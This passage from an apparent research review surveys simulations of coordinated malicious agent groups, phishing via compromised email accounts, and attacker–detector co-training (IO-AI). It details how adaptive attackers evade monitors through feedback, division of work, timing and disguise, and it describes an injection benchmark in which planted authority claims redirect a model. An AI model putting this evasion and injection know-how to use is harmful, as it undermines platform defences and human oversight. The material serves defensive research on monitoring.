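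Orlando and colleagues measured how alike the campaign agents' posts were by turning each post into an embedding and calculating the cosine similarity of each pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. They used a similar calculation to measure overlap in what the agents reshared. They also ran a larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign, for 300 time steps.

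| Average similarity between campaign agents | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Joint decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, 50-agent runs | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Posts, 500-agent simulation | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Reshares, 50-agent runs | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Reshares, 500-agent simulation | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

In the 50-agent runs, knowing their teammates barely made agents' posts more alike, with similarity rising from 0.86 to 0.87. Orlando and colleagues report this rise as highly significant, but they compared all pairs of posts. Pairs that share a post or come from the same run are not independent, so their test probably overstates the evidence. The rise was larger in the 500-agent simulation, where knowing teammates made posts slightly more alike than joint decisions did. Orlando and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs for that simulation, so the order of these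 two conditions may be due to chance.

Most of the similarity between the campaign agents' posts was present when the agents shared only a goal and knew nothing about one another. In that condition they scored 0.86, while the ordinary users, who ran on the same model, scored 0.63. Some of this gap probably exists because the ordinary users included both sides of the political argument. Even so, giving ten copies of a model the same goal seems to increase the similarity of their posts more than telling them who their teammates are.

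Telling the agents who their teammates were had a clearer effect on whom they promoted. The share that went to members of their own group rose from 83 to 96 percent for reshares and from 47 to 64 percent for comments. Orlando and colleagues conclude that simply revealing teammates can produce nearly as much coordination as deliberation does. But the instructions that named the teammates also ordered the agents to coordinate with them and called coordination "not optional", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from that of the order.

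In their joint discussions, the agents repeatedly proposed the same five strategies: boost posts that are already doing well, keep the message consistent, engage receptive users, promote one another, and use shared phrases. The experiment's design probably contributed to this narrow range. The discussion instructions were to focus on message consistency, audience engagement and collaboration, which together cover all five strategies. The coordinating agent also ranked recommendations by popularity, so an idea that only one agent had would rarely have reached the group.

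A network monitor like the one Pacheco and colleagues describe would probably have found these agents easily, because overlapping reshares are one of the traces it can use. Finding them would not be evidence of the monitor's strength, though, because the simulation gave the agents no reason to avoid resembling one another. The results also depend on the model. Orlando and colleagues tried several smaller models, which often struggled to write posts that fitted the campaign, so a model more capable than Llama 3.3 might well coordinate differently.

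### Groups that lose members to bans

In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, 100 malicious agents faced warnings and bans. Most of them ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and each experiment ran ten times. Groups without a leader did more harm than groups with one. Their false stories got more likes and reposts, and in a second scenario, where the agents defrauded shoppers on a simulated e-commerce site, they made more sales and profit.

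Ren and colleagues attribute the difference in harm to variety. Agents without a leader behaved in more diverse ways and explored the platform more thoroughly, while a shared controller made its agents behave more alike. If this explanation is right, researchers who use a single planning model to direct all the attackers may unintentionally be making them less varied. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference in harm. Ren and colleagues illustrate it with agents' written reflections, including one about varying topics and pacing, one about exploiting the recommendation system, and one about relying on quiet follows and likes. These tactics differ, but nobody tested whether they require different responses from a monitor.

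Ren and colleagues also raised the number of malicious agents from 1 to 100 while holding the number of initial posts constant. Many agents that each acted rarely achieved more than a single agent that acted often, though each additional agent eventually added less than the one before. Accounts that rarely act are also harder for a platform to monitor, because they leave little history to judge them by.

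After a ban, the surviving agents received a list of the banned accounts and a record of their recent actions. Their instructions were to avoid similar behaviour but keep spreading misinformation. This is fairly realistic, since a real operator knows which of their accounts have disappeared and what those accounts were doing. But the instructions also shaped the lessons the agents could draw. Each agent had to say which actions it should take more or less often and, for actions that involved writing, how to change the content. An agent could conclude, for example, that it should post less and comment more politely, but it was not asked to propose that another member take over its job.

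The agents had little control over timing either. In one reflection that Ren and colleagues print, an agent considers changing when it posts, but the simulator wakes each agent at random, with an average probability of 2 percent per time step. An agent could choose only whether to act when it woke. It would wake about twice in 100 time steps, so most of what it learned had to come from other members. When Ren and colleagues stopped the agents from sharing reflections, the groups adapted less and did less harm.

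The detector in these experiments read one account at a time, but Ren and colleagues also looked for groups. They sorted the 1,000 agents into 20 clusters, one of which consisted mainly of malicious agents, and they present this as a possible basis for defence. However, they clustered the agents by their reflections, private notes in which the malicious agents discuss how to spread misinformation. A real platform could not read these notes, and clustering by public posts might have separated the malicious agents much less cleanly.

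### Compromised email accounts that support one another

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the problem from social media to office email. They used records from 149 email accounts at Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, and had GPT-4o-mini play the account holders. An attacker controlled between one and five of these accounts and used them to send phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to open a harmful link or attachment.

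The compromised accounts worked together in one of two ways. In information sharing, they pooled their past emails, and one account used them to write the phishing message. In collaboration, one account sent the phishing message and the others sent supporting messages that made it more believable. Miao and colleagues do not describe the attackers getting any feedback from the detectors.

Four detectors judged the emails. One was the simulated recipient, whose instructions included a warning about phishing. The second, Glimpse, detects text written by a language model. The other two, which Miao and colleagues call BERT-A and BERT-B, are small language models trained to recognise phishing. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen phishing email as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect detector would score 1 and random guessing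 would score 0.5, so a lower AUC means a more successful attack.

| Detector | One account | Two collaborating | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated recipient | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Glimpse | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| BERT-A | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| BERT-B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

In simulations by Miao and colleagues, collaborating accounts evaded three of the four detectors better than single accounts did, but their emails were slightly easier for Glimpse to detect. These results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that groups consistently evade detection better. Almost all of the gain came from the second account, and attacks with four or five accounts mostly did worse than attacks with two, whereas Miao and colleagues conclude that the gain from extra accounts eventually levels off. Simulated recipients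 missed 48.5 percent of phishing emails from single accounts, 75 percent of those from collaborating pairs, and 65 percent of those from groups of five. Each figure is based on 100 phishing emails to ten recipients, and the choice of recipients depended on the size of the group, so the differences between larger groups may come from chance or the choice of recipients. Sharing information without sending supporting messages helped little, and the benefit was consistent only against the simulated recipients.

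Choosing the right target could matter more than adding accounts. When the attacker controlled one senior manager's account and wrote to someone two levels below that manager, the simulated recipients' AUC was 0.46, lower than for any collaborating group. Miao and colleagues did not test whether a group that chose its targets this way would do even better.

The same experiments provide some of the most direct evidence that a simulated group can settle into a narrow family of attacks. Miao and colleagues sorted the phishing emails into six types by purpose or pretext. Single accounts that used past correspondence to write to their most frequent contacts spread their emails fairly evenly, with 11 to 20 percent in each type. Collaborating groups put 84 to 92 percent of theirs into three types: stealing passwords, impersonating someone in authority, and posing as a business contact to commit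 fraud. They sent almost no malware and never tried to gather information for a later attack.

Among the single accounts, simulated recipients missed 11 of the 12 emails that tried to gather information and 16 of the 19 that carried malware, but none of the 20 that tried to steal passwords. The collaborating groups nevertheless kept trying to steal passwords and dropped or nearly dropped the other two types. An attacker who could see the results would presumably have done the opposite. The numbers are small, and the attackers' instructions, which Miao and colleagues withhold for ethical reasons, may be partly responsible for the groups' choices. Still, this is a clear example of a simulated population that leaves out damaging attacks because of the model's tendencies or its prompt, not because a better attack has replaced them.

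All four detectors, including the recipient, judged one email at a time. The recipient could take earlier correspondence into account, which is how supporting messages could persuade it. For a group-level monitor, the same messages would be additional evidence of an attack, because several accounts would be vouching for one suspicious request within a short period. The advantage of collaboration might therefore shrink or reverse against such a monitor, which Miao and colleagues did not test.

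Miao and colleagues found a problem that would affect any simulated test of timing. Without intervention, their simulated employees started fewer and fewer conversations until the network went quiet. Adding real messages from 10 percent of the accounts kept the network active, but the agents then replied too much. The researchers fixed this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They fitted it to the real emails and used it to decide when each agent became active. Their measure of error in the daily rhythm was 0.58 when all agents became active at fixed intervals, 0.36 when the language model set the times, and 0.15 with the Hawkes process. If the innocent accounts in a simulation are active at unrealistic times, researchers cannot trust the false-positive rate they measure for a monitor that relies on timing.

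### What an attacker gains from repeated attempts

None of these experiments isolates the value of feedback, but *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) does so for a simpler case with one attacker and one defender. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model performs an office task, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, while an attacker controls part of what the model reads. In one scenario, the attacker tries to get a rejected research paper accepted by planting false claims of authority in its authors' rebuttal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scoring, while the defender began each round with no memory of the previous ones.

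In simulations by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of contests in round one, depending on the defender, and in 7.9 to 16.8 percent by round 15. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so it might have gone higher with more rounds. Their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML gives a slightly higher range of 8.3 to 19.0 percent for 15 rounds.

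More rounds give an attacker both more attempts and more information, and Jain and colleagues separated these effects in three of the scenarios. Attackers given 15 attempts and a record of what had happened so far won 13 of 36 contests, while those given 15 attempts without the record won none of 36. With so few contests, the true success rate without a record could still be as high as about 10 percent. Thousands of runs by attackers who never learn how the monitor responded may therefore be a less informative test of a monitor than a few runs by attackers who do.

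Memory also helped the defender. In a separate test, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against a defender that forgot each round and 17 of 54 against one that remembered them. When Jain and colleagues adapted the attackers' instructions to a continuing conversation, the attackers won only 8 of 54. Like a group-level monitor, a defender that remembers earlier attempts can recognise several harmless-looking requests as parts of one attack. But here all the attempts arrived in a single conversation. A real attacker can spread them across accounts, and linking those accounts is the hard part of group-level monitoring.

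Jain and colleagues also report that pooling the three attacking models uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model. They counted inputs as distinct unless they were exact duplicates, and there were no duplicates, so the number of distinct inputs equals the number of wins. The three models together had three times as many contests as one model, so their higher total does not show that a mixed attacker population is more varied.

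The number of scenarios in which an attacker won is a better, though still rough, measure of variety. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the Opus attacker alone won in seven scenarios, and the other two attackers added none. Against GPT-5.4, the total rose from eight to nine, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from nine to twelve. Mixing models added variety against two of the three defenders, but much less than the count of distinct inputs suggests.

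The successful attacks also transferred poorly to other defenders. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 of them against all three defenders. They worked 67 percent of the time against the defender they had originally beaten and 12 percent of the time against the others. If attacks on group-level monitors behave similarly, testing a new monitor with attacks that beat the old one would make it look safer than it is. Researchers would therefore have to let the attackers adapt again after every significant change to the monitor.

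### Attackers that hold back

Feedback helps only if the model keeps trying to attack. Jain and colleagues note that language models sometimes refuse to generate an attack, and that human testers can pursue strategies that these models avoid. In a group simulation, an attacker may also accept its role and then gradually abandon it. In a preliminary experiment on group decisions, ten language-model agents invested shared resources over 30 rounds under different voting rules. Some had instructions to waste the resources while appearing reasonable, but they drifted towards cooperation as the rounds went on. The group's decisions broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of its members.

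The designers of the experiment treated the drift as a failure to get adversarial behaviour out of the models, although the outcomes alone could suggest that voting protects a group well against sabotage. A monitor's results can be misread in the same way, since a falling miss rate could mean either that the monitor has improved or that some of the attackers have stopped attacking. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking how much harm the attackers attempt in each round, or by running the same attackers with the monitor switched off.

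### Which conditions the studies meet

A full simulation of the threat would need a group of attackers that learns from a group-level monitor's responses and can change how it divides, times and disguises its work. The table compares the four simulations above with two studies that later sections describe in detail. In one, Tian and Rizoiu trained simulated propaganda accounts against a detector. In the other, Brown and colleagues recruited people to attack their monitor.

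| Study | Several coordinated members | Learns from the detector's response | Shifts work among members | Changes timing | Changes disguise | Group-level detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | Yes | No detector | Partly, through joint plans | Partly, by staying silent | No reason to hide | No detector |
| Ren and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly through a leader | Barely, since agents wake at random | Yes | No |
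| Miao and colleagues | Yes | No | No, roles are fixed | Not tested | Varies the pretext, without feedback | No |
| Jain and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tian and Rizoiu | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, through emotion and type of post | No |
| Brown and colleagues | Yes, accounts run by people | Yes | Up to the testers | Up to the testers | Up to the testers | Yes |

None of the five simulations includes a group-level detector, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a simulated group can learn to evade one, or on how many different ways it would find. Brown and colleagues did test a group-level monitor against attackers who could learn from it, but those attackers were people.

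No simulation in the table also lets a group of attackers control its division of work, timing and disguise together while learning from a detector, even one that checks accounts one at a time. Ren's agents learn as a group but cannot choose when to act. Tian and Rizoiu's accounts do learn when to act, but each works alone. The split in the earlier example, which divides the work among small cells that share neither timing nor content, requires control over at least the division of work and timing, so the attackers in these simulations could not have discovered it by learning from a monitor.

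## Attackers and detectors trained against each other

A platform retrains its detector when it discovers accounts that the detector missed, so a persistent attacker has to keep adapting. In most of the simulations above, nobody retrained the detector, so an attacker that found one good disguise could keep it. In co-evolution, researchers train an attacker and a detector in turn, each against the other. This might produce a wider range of attackers, because each new detector can make the previous disguise useless.

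Earlier researchers trained only the attacker. In *Socialbots on Fire*, Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021) built a bot account from two learners that shared a reward. One learner chose whether to tweet, retweet, reply or mention someone, and the other chose which user to win as a follower. The reward grew with the number of people the bot could reach, and the game ended when a detector caught it. The detector checked the bot after every 20 actions, using ten simple measures such as its ratio of retweets to tweets, and had an F1 of about 0.90 on real accounts. After winning every available follower, 98 percent of the trained bots were still undetected, compared with 64 and 56 percent of bots that chose followers by standard rules. The trained bots befriended ordinary users first and approached influential ones later.

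Le and colleagues never retrained the detector, so their bots needed only one way to keep those ten measures in a normal range. They also released 90 bots into a combined network of 135,000 users, but each bot had its own part of the network. Le and colleagues left the study of bots that work towards a common goal for future research.

### How IO-AI trains both sides

Tian and Rizoiu train both sides in a system called IO-AI, where IO stands for information operation, a common term for a covert influence campaign. They chose 20 campaigns from Twitter's takedown archives, the published records of accounts the company removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns. The archives were dated October 2018 to February 2021. They used 12 campaigns for training and kept eight for testing. For innocent accounts, they used real Twitter histories that resembled the campaigns in topic and volume of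 activity.

Tian and Rizoiu's first attacker is a clone of the archived accounts. A model learns from an account's history to predict what the real operator did next. It predicts the emotion of the next post, then whether the account writes or retweets given that emotion, and then how long it waits given both. This lets the clone learn, for example, that an operator pauses longer before writing an angry post than before retweeting one. When the researchers made the model predict the three independently, its evasion rate after training was 4.3 percentage points lower on average.

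The researchers made two more starting attackers from the clone. The engagement-pretrained attacker was trained to prefer posts that a separate model predicted would draw more comments, shares and other reactions. The detector-pretrained attacker was trained to evade a fixed detector. Each of the three starting attackers then played three games, one with a reward for evasion, one with a reward for predicted engagement, and one with an equal mix of the two. In a tenth game, the clone stayed fixed and only the detector learned.

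The detector reads an account's history one post at a time. After each post it can wait for another, flag the account, or pass it as innocent. A correct decision earns 1 point, a false alarm loses 1, missing a campaign account loses 2, and each wait loses a small amount. Ignoring the penalty for waiting, if an account has probability *q* of belonging to a campaign, flagging it earns 2*q* − 1 on average and passing it earns 1 − 3*q*. Flagging is better whenever *q* is above 0.4, so a well-trained detector will flag some accounts that are slightly more likely to be innocent than not.

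In each round of training, the attacker updates while the detector stays fixed, and then they swap. To keep the two from cycling through the same strategies, like the bursts and staggers in the earlier example, Tian and Rizoiu sometimes have the attacker play an older version of the detector, or the detector train on stored games by an older attacker. They draw these old opponents evenly from the whole history, whereas PSRO would compute an equilibrium mix of them. Using old opponents makes forgetting less likely, but it does not guarantee that either side has found a best response. Because the penalties are unequal, the game is also not zero-sum, so the guarantees described earlier would not apply even if both sides had found best responses. Training stops when the rewards and the miss rate have stayed nearly constant for long enough, or when it reaches a fixed limit. As with PSRO, a constant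 miss rate may mean only that the learner has stopped finding improvements.

The last stage trains one detector against all ten attackers, introduced from easiest to hardest. Tian and Rizoiu rank the attackers through cross-play, in which every attacker plays the final detectors from all ten games, including nine that it never trained against. An attacker's difficulty is the average rate at which these detectors miss it. The new detector starts with the easiest attacker, and the next one joins when the detector's miss rate and false-positive rate are both low enough, or after a maximum time. Among the attackers that have joined, the detector practises most on those it currently misses most.

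Ranking attackers by average difficulty can hide those that reliably beat only a few detectors. An attacker that always got past two of the ten detectors and never the other eight would have a difficulty of 0.2 and might join early as an easy case, even though a platform running either of those two detectors would miss it every time.

### What the detector gained

The table compares four detectors from the study. The static detector trained only on the 12 archived campaigns. The second trained in games against detector-pretrained attackers. The last two trained against all ten attackers, one in random order and the other from easy to hard. F1 is the average of the F1 for campaign accounts and the F1 for innocent accounts, on a test set with equal numbers of both. An unseen actor is a state or organisation whose campaigns were not in the training data. The last column shows the highest miss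 rate that new attackers reached after training against the finished detector.

| Detector | Miss rate, simulated attackers | False-positive rate | F1, unseen actors | Highest miss rate after new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Detector-pretrained attackers only | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| All ten, random order | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| All ten, easy to hard | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

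The easy-to-hard detector missed 65 percent fewer simulated attackers than the static one, without more false alarms. It needed 5.1 posts on average to catch an account, compared with 4.8 for the static detector. But the test used the same ten simulated attackers the detector had trained against, in new games. Its miss rate of 0.15 is therefore evidence that it learned to handle those ten, but doesn't show how it would do against others.

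The order of training had a large effect. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a detector against the ten attackers from hardest to easiest, and it scored only 0.67 on unseen actors, no better than one trained only against detector-pretrained attackers. All three versions used the same attackers, so variety can't explain the difference between 0.67 and 0.81. A detector may fail to benefit from a varied attacker population because it trains against the difficult attackers too early.

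Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Against detector-pretrained attackers, the static detector has a reported F1 of 0.28 and a miss rate of 0.46. With its reported false-positive rate of 0.12, that miss rate would give an F1 of about 0.70, so the two results cannot come from the same test at the same threshold. The easy-to-hard detector does much better in both, so the direction of the improvement is more certain than its size.

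### Different starts, different disguises

Tian and Rizoiu compared each of the nine trained attackers with the unchanged clone, using the same fixed detector. They estimated the changes in survival, roughly the chance of reaching the end of a game without a flag, and in predicted reactions per post. They call the survival estimate a descriptive diagnostic because the detector's decisions to pass accounts distort it. The combined reward figures below follow from the differences they report.

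| Starting attacker | Reward | Change in survival (percentage points) | Change in predicted reactions per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | Evasion | +17 | about +3 |
| Engagement-pretrained | Evasion | +25 | about +19 |
| Detector-pretrained | Evasion | +32 | about +3 |
| Cloned | Engagement | −11 | +6 |
| Engagement-pretrained | Engagement | +2 | about +45 |
| Detector-pretrained | Engagement | −5 | +5 |
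| Cloned | Both | +5 | about +8 |
| Engagement-pretrained | Both | +13 | about +40 |
| Detector-pretrained | Both | +29 | about +14 |

The three attackers had the same reward for evasion but learned to behave differently. The detector-pretrained attacker waited longer between actions and retweeted less, much as ordinary users do. The fixed detector took an average of 9.1 posts to decide about it, compared with 3.2 for the cloned attacker. The engagement-pretrained attacker learned to evade detection and kept its lead in predicted reactions. The cloned attacker stayed closest to the archived accounts.

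The behaviour each attacker started with only partly explains the differences between them. During the games, only the cloned attacker was penalised for moving away from its original behaviour. When Tian and Rizoiu removed the penalty, cloned attackers evaded detection 5 to 8 points more often, close to the 8-point gap between the cloned and engagement-pretrained attackers. The detector-pretrained attacker had also trained against a detector that learned from the same archives as the one used to measure survival. The three might have become more alike if they had all been equally free to change and had equal training against such a detector.

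Strategic diversity depends on whether these disguises require different responses from a detector. One can test this by training a detector against one kind of attacker and measuring how well it catches the others. The F1 scores below measure this.

| Detector trained against | Cloned attackers | Engagement-pretrained attackers | Detector-pretrained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned attackers | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
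| Engagement-pretrained attackers | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Detector-pretrained attackers | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All ten, easy to hard | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Of the three specialised detectors, the one trained against a given kind of attacker did best against it. This is good evidence that the attackers differ in ways that matter to a detector. But the detector trained against all ten attackers did better than every specialist, even against the attackers that the specialist had trained on. In the earlier example, a platform had to trade off catching bursts against catching staggers. The disguises in IO-AI do not seem to force such a choice, since one detector can learn them all.

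The study's results also suggest how to vary an attacker population. Across 45 runs, five for each of the nine games, the reward explained 69 percent of the variance in survival gains, the starting attacker 18 percent, and the interaction between them 8 percent. Differences between repeated runs of the same game accounted for only about 5 percent. Rerunning one game with new random seeds would therefore add little variety, at least as measured by survival, and less than changing the reward or the starting attacker. These percentages do not directly measure the diversity of strategies, because two attackers with equal survival rates can still use different disguises.

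Attackers rewarded only for engagement mostly became easier to catch. The engagement-pretrained one learned to retweet highly emotional posts about once a minute, while the clone retweeted about once every ten minutes. The archived campaigns also retweeted emotional posts rapidly, so the static detector had already learned to flag this behavior. The detector's score against these attackers rose from 0.73 to 0.92 as they trained. Survival fell for two of the three starting attackers and rose by only 2 points for the engagement-pretrained one.

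This matters for tests of monitors because real operators want an audience. An attacker trained only to evade can succeed by doing little that anyone notices, so the monitor's miss rate against it may overstate the harm that gets through. Under the combined reward, the detector-pretrained attacker's survival rate fell by only 3 points, while its predicted reactions rose by about 11 per post. The engagement-pretrained attacker drew far more predicted reactions but survived much less often. A real operator could reasonably prefer either, so an attacker population should include both. However, the reactions are a model's forecasts, and the study has no evidence on how real users would respond to the simulated posts.

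### Rewarding attackers for being different

Researchers can also reward variety directly. Rivas and Piplai (2026) did this in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, using simulated attackers that disguise malicious network traffic. Each attacker learns to make small changes to the numbers that describe a packet of data, so that a detector classifies the packet as harmless. The attacker gets one reward for evading the detector and another for making changes that are consistent with its own earlier ones and distinct from those of other attackers. The second reward is the cosine similarity between the attacker's latest change and its own accumulated changes, minus the average similarity between its accumulated changes and those of the other attackers. Four attackers that all made the same change every time would each earn 1 −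 1 = 0, while four that each kept to their own direction, unrelated to the others, would each earn 1 − 0 = 1.

In the main experiment, four attackers took turns, and the detector was retrained after each one. Its accuracy after each attack, before retraining, was 89, 35, 7 and 4 percent, and retraining brought it back to between 88 and 98 percent each time. Rivas and Piplai conclude that a series of different attackers keeps exposing new weaknesses in a detector that adapts only to past attacks.

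Another experiment by Rivas and Piplai casts doubt on the role of variety. One attacker attacked three times, with retraining between attacks, and accuracy after each attack was 89, 32 and 5 percent. A single attacker therefore did as much damage in three rounds as three different attackers had done. They compare their results with earlier work in which accuracy fell to about 68 percent, but a better comparison would be the same four attackers trained without the reward for distinctness.

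The evidence of diversity is a set of plots that reduce the attackers' changes to two dimensions, in which most attackers form separate clouds. The plots suggest that the training worked as intended, since it rewards attackers for moving in different directions. But changes in different directions may still fail against the same retrained detector. Retraining a detector on one attacker and testing it on another, as in the table for IO-AI, would show whether they do. The detector also classifies packets one at a time, so the experiment provides little evidence about monitors that have to connect several accounts.

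### One account at a time

Each IO-AI attacker controls a single account, so a thousand games produce a thousand separate accounts that follow the same policy but share no plan. The study's miss rates therefore don't estimate how often a group-level monitor would fail against accounts that work together.

Real operations divide their work among accounts. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 99 Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert accounts, and found three groups: 50 accounts mostly started discussions, 31 mostly posted top-level comments in them, and 18 behaved more like ordinary users. A policy for one account could learn any of these roles, but not how many accounts to put in each or when to change the balance.

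Reinforcement learning can train a controller to run several accounts at once. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment in which people used a purpose-built social network containing four simulated campaigns. One trained controller ran the 20 bots in each campaign, deciding which would post, like, follow or stay quiet. It started with five active bots and could bring in the other 15 as the platform suspended accounts. Its reward rose when bots gained human followers or shifted opinions, and fell when the platform suspended a bot.

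Detectors trained on standard collections of older bots did poorly against these campaigns, with F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.68. The 0.68 came from a detector that flagged every account. Retraining one detector on the new bots raised its best useful score from 0.56 to 0.72. La Gatta and colleagues were comparing human and automated detection, so they did not measure how many ways the controllers had learned to divide the work. The platform's own detector, which decided on the suspensions, classified accounts individually, so the controllers had to learn how to replace a lost account but had little reason to hide the connections between the rest.

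Even with one account, an IO-AI attacker has few choices. It can't decide which links to share, which hashtags to use, whom to answer or how to present its profile. Network monitors rely on several of these features, so an attacker facing such a monitor would probably change them if it could.

One fixed language model writes all the attackers' posts, so the detector might have learned to recognise that model's style. Tian and Rizoiu checked this by removing the text features and, separately, by having the same model rewrite the innocent users' posts. Neither change moved any of the main results by more than 2 points, so style is unlikely to explain the detector's success. These checks don't cover an attacker that learns to vary its writing in response to the detector.

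### New attacks and unseen campaigns

In one of two further tests that go beyond the ten original attackers, Tian and Rizoiu froze the finished detectors and trained new attackers for 100 iterations to evade each one, using every kind of starting attacker and five new random seeds. The easy-to-hard detector's miss rate rose from 12–16 percent to 18–23 percent. The static detector's rose from 28–46 percent to 52–81 percent, and the fastest attackers pushed it past 50 percent after about 14 iterations. This is strong evidence that the easy-to-hard detector had not simply memorised the ten original attackers.

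Random changes would have been a much weaker test. When Schneider and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the actions in their dataset of Reddit histories with random ones, the F1 of their most robust detector fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. With half the actions replaced, all their behavioural detectors still scored above 0.80. The platforms and detectors differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a detector that tolerates random changes this well may do badly against an attacker that chooses which actions to change.

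The new attackers in IO-AI had the same starting points and the same three choices as the old ones. The highest miss rate against the easy-to-hard detector, 23 percent, came from cloned attackers, which were again penalised for departing from archived behaviour. They might have done several points better without the penalty, and might also have improved with more than 100 iterations. Apart from measurement error, 23 percent is therefore a lower bound on the miss rate an attacker could achieve with these choices. It does not measure what an attacker with more choices could do.

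The other test uses the eight campaigns kept out of training. People ran these campaigns, so they can include behaviour that the simulation would never produce. Tian and Rizoiu found that standard detectors based on text, on how posts spread, or on both had an average F1 between 0.84 and 0.92 on the state they had trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on another.

Training against simulated attackers improved detection of unseen actors. The easy-to-hard detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the static detector. It outperformed the static detector on all eleven groups of accounts that Tian and Rizoiu examined. The gains ranged from 13 points for the IRA, which the training data covered well, to 24 points for a Ghanaian and Nigerian operation with no counterpart in the training data. It also did better on later campaigns, scoring 0.79 to the static detector's 0.55 when both were trained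 on campaigns from 2018 and 2019 and tested on campaigns from 2021.

Comparing accounts with one another improved detection almost as much, without any simulated attackers. *IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model with a neural network that analyzes connections between accounts. In tests by Tian and Rizoiu, it scored 0.79 on unseen actors. Both detectors' scores varied by about 0.03 between training runs, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 is too small to show which is better. The method in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), which merges several networks of similar accounts, scored 0.70, and the best published detector that judged accounts individually scored 0.65. A natural next step would be to train a network detector against simulated groups, but IO-AI would first need attackers that can act as a group.

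Neither test shows how well the detectors would work against real operators who adapt to them. The held-out campaigns were real, but their operators were not responding to these detectors, and the archive included only campaigns that Twitter had caught. The new simulated attackers did respond, but only in ways the simulation allowed. Tian and Rizoiu also kept only campaigns with at least 60 percent of posts in English, so the results may not carry over to operations in other languages.

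### How far a new campaign is from known ones

To help platforms predict which campaigns their detectors are likely to miss, Tian and Rizoiu define a behavioural distance between two groups of accounts that requires only their posting histories. They clone a policy from each group, give both clones the same moments from real histories, and compare the probabilities each assigns to the next action. The distance is the sum of the differences in emotion, type of post and timing. The first two range from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common, and one unit of timing is a tenfold change in waiting time. Suppose two groups express the same emotions, but one always retweets after a minute and the other always writes its own post after ten minutes. Their distance is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

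Tian and Rizoiu calculated the distance for 18 pairs of training and test groups. Detectors tended to do worse on more distant groups, with a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would mean that performance always fell as distance increased. Distance is useful for deciding which campaigns to test first, but it leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained. Many of the pairs also share a group, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent comparisons would.

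Chinese accounts mostly fit the pattern. They were 0.69 away from the IRA's accounts, more than the median distance of 0.62, and a detector trained on the IRA scored only 0.55 on them. Accounts that Tian and Rizoiu attribute to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, did not fit. They were the closest group to the IRA, at 0.42, and the IRA-trained detector did better on them than on any other group, with an F1 of 0.72. Yet the static detector, which had trained on all 12 campaigns, missed 58 percent of the GRU accounts when Tian and Rizoiu set its threshold to flag 10 percent of innocent accounts. That was its worst result among the four archives they tested this way. The easy-to-hard detector missed 27 percent.

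The archive file contains only 51 accounts, so these percentages correspond to about 30 and 14 missed accounts. The link to military intelligence is also less direct than the label suggests. Twitter's *disclosing networks of state linked information operations* tied the network only to "Russian state actors". The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of February 2021 Twitter Takedowns* (2021) adds that a handful of the accounts had appeared in an earlier report about a Facebook network attributed to the Russian military. Many of the accounts posed as news outlets or nonexistent people. Some claimed to be in Syria, and others spread anti-NATO messages.

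The accounts' posting habits may explain why the static detector missed so many of them. Only 14 percent of their tweets were retweets, compared with 38 percent in the IRA's 2018 archive, so a detector trained to detect rapid retweeting would have found little of it. About 87 percent of their tweets came through Twitter's own website or web app instead of a scheduling tool, and their most-liked English posts were original.

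This case challenges the idea, discussed earlier, that testing a finite set of attackers can bound the miss rate for others that behave similarly. The static detector missed most of the GRU accounts, even though by behavioural distance they were similar to accounts it caught 90 percent of the time. A distance based on more features, such as the software used to post, might have separated the two groups, but researchers would have to know which features matter before they encountered the campaign that the detector misses.

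## Measurements of how trained attackers narrow

The attackers in IO-AI learned different disguises partly because Tian and Rizoiu gave them different starting points and rewards. But a single attacker with a single reward tends to start with many methods and end with a few. The most detailed measurements of this narrowing come from automated red teaming, in which one language model learns to write prompts that get another model to do something harmful. These attackers work alone, so the measurements are only indirect evidence about coordinated groups.

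### How a reward for success favours one method

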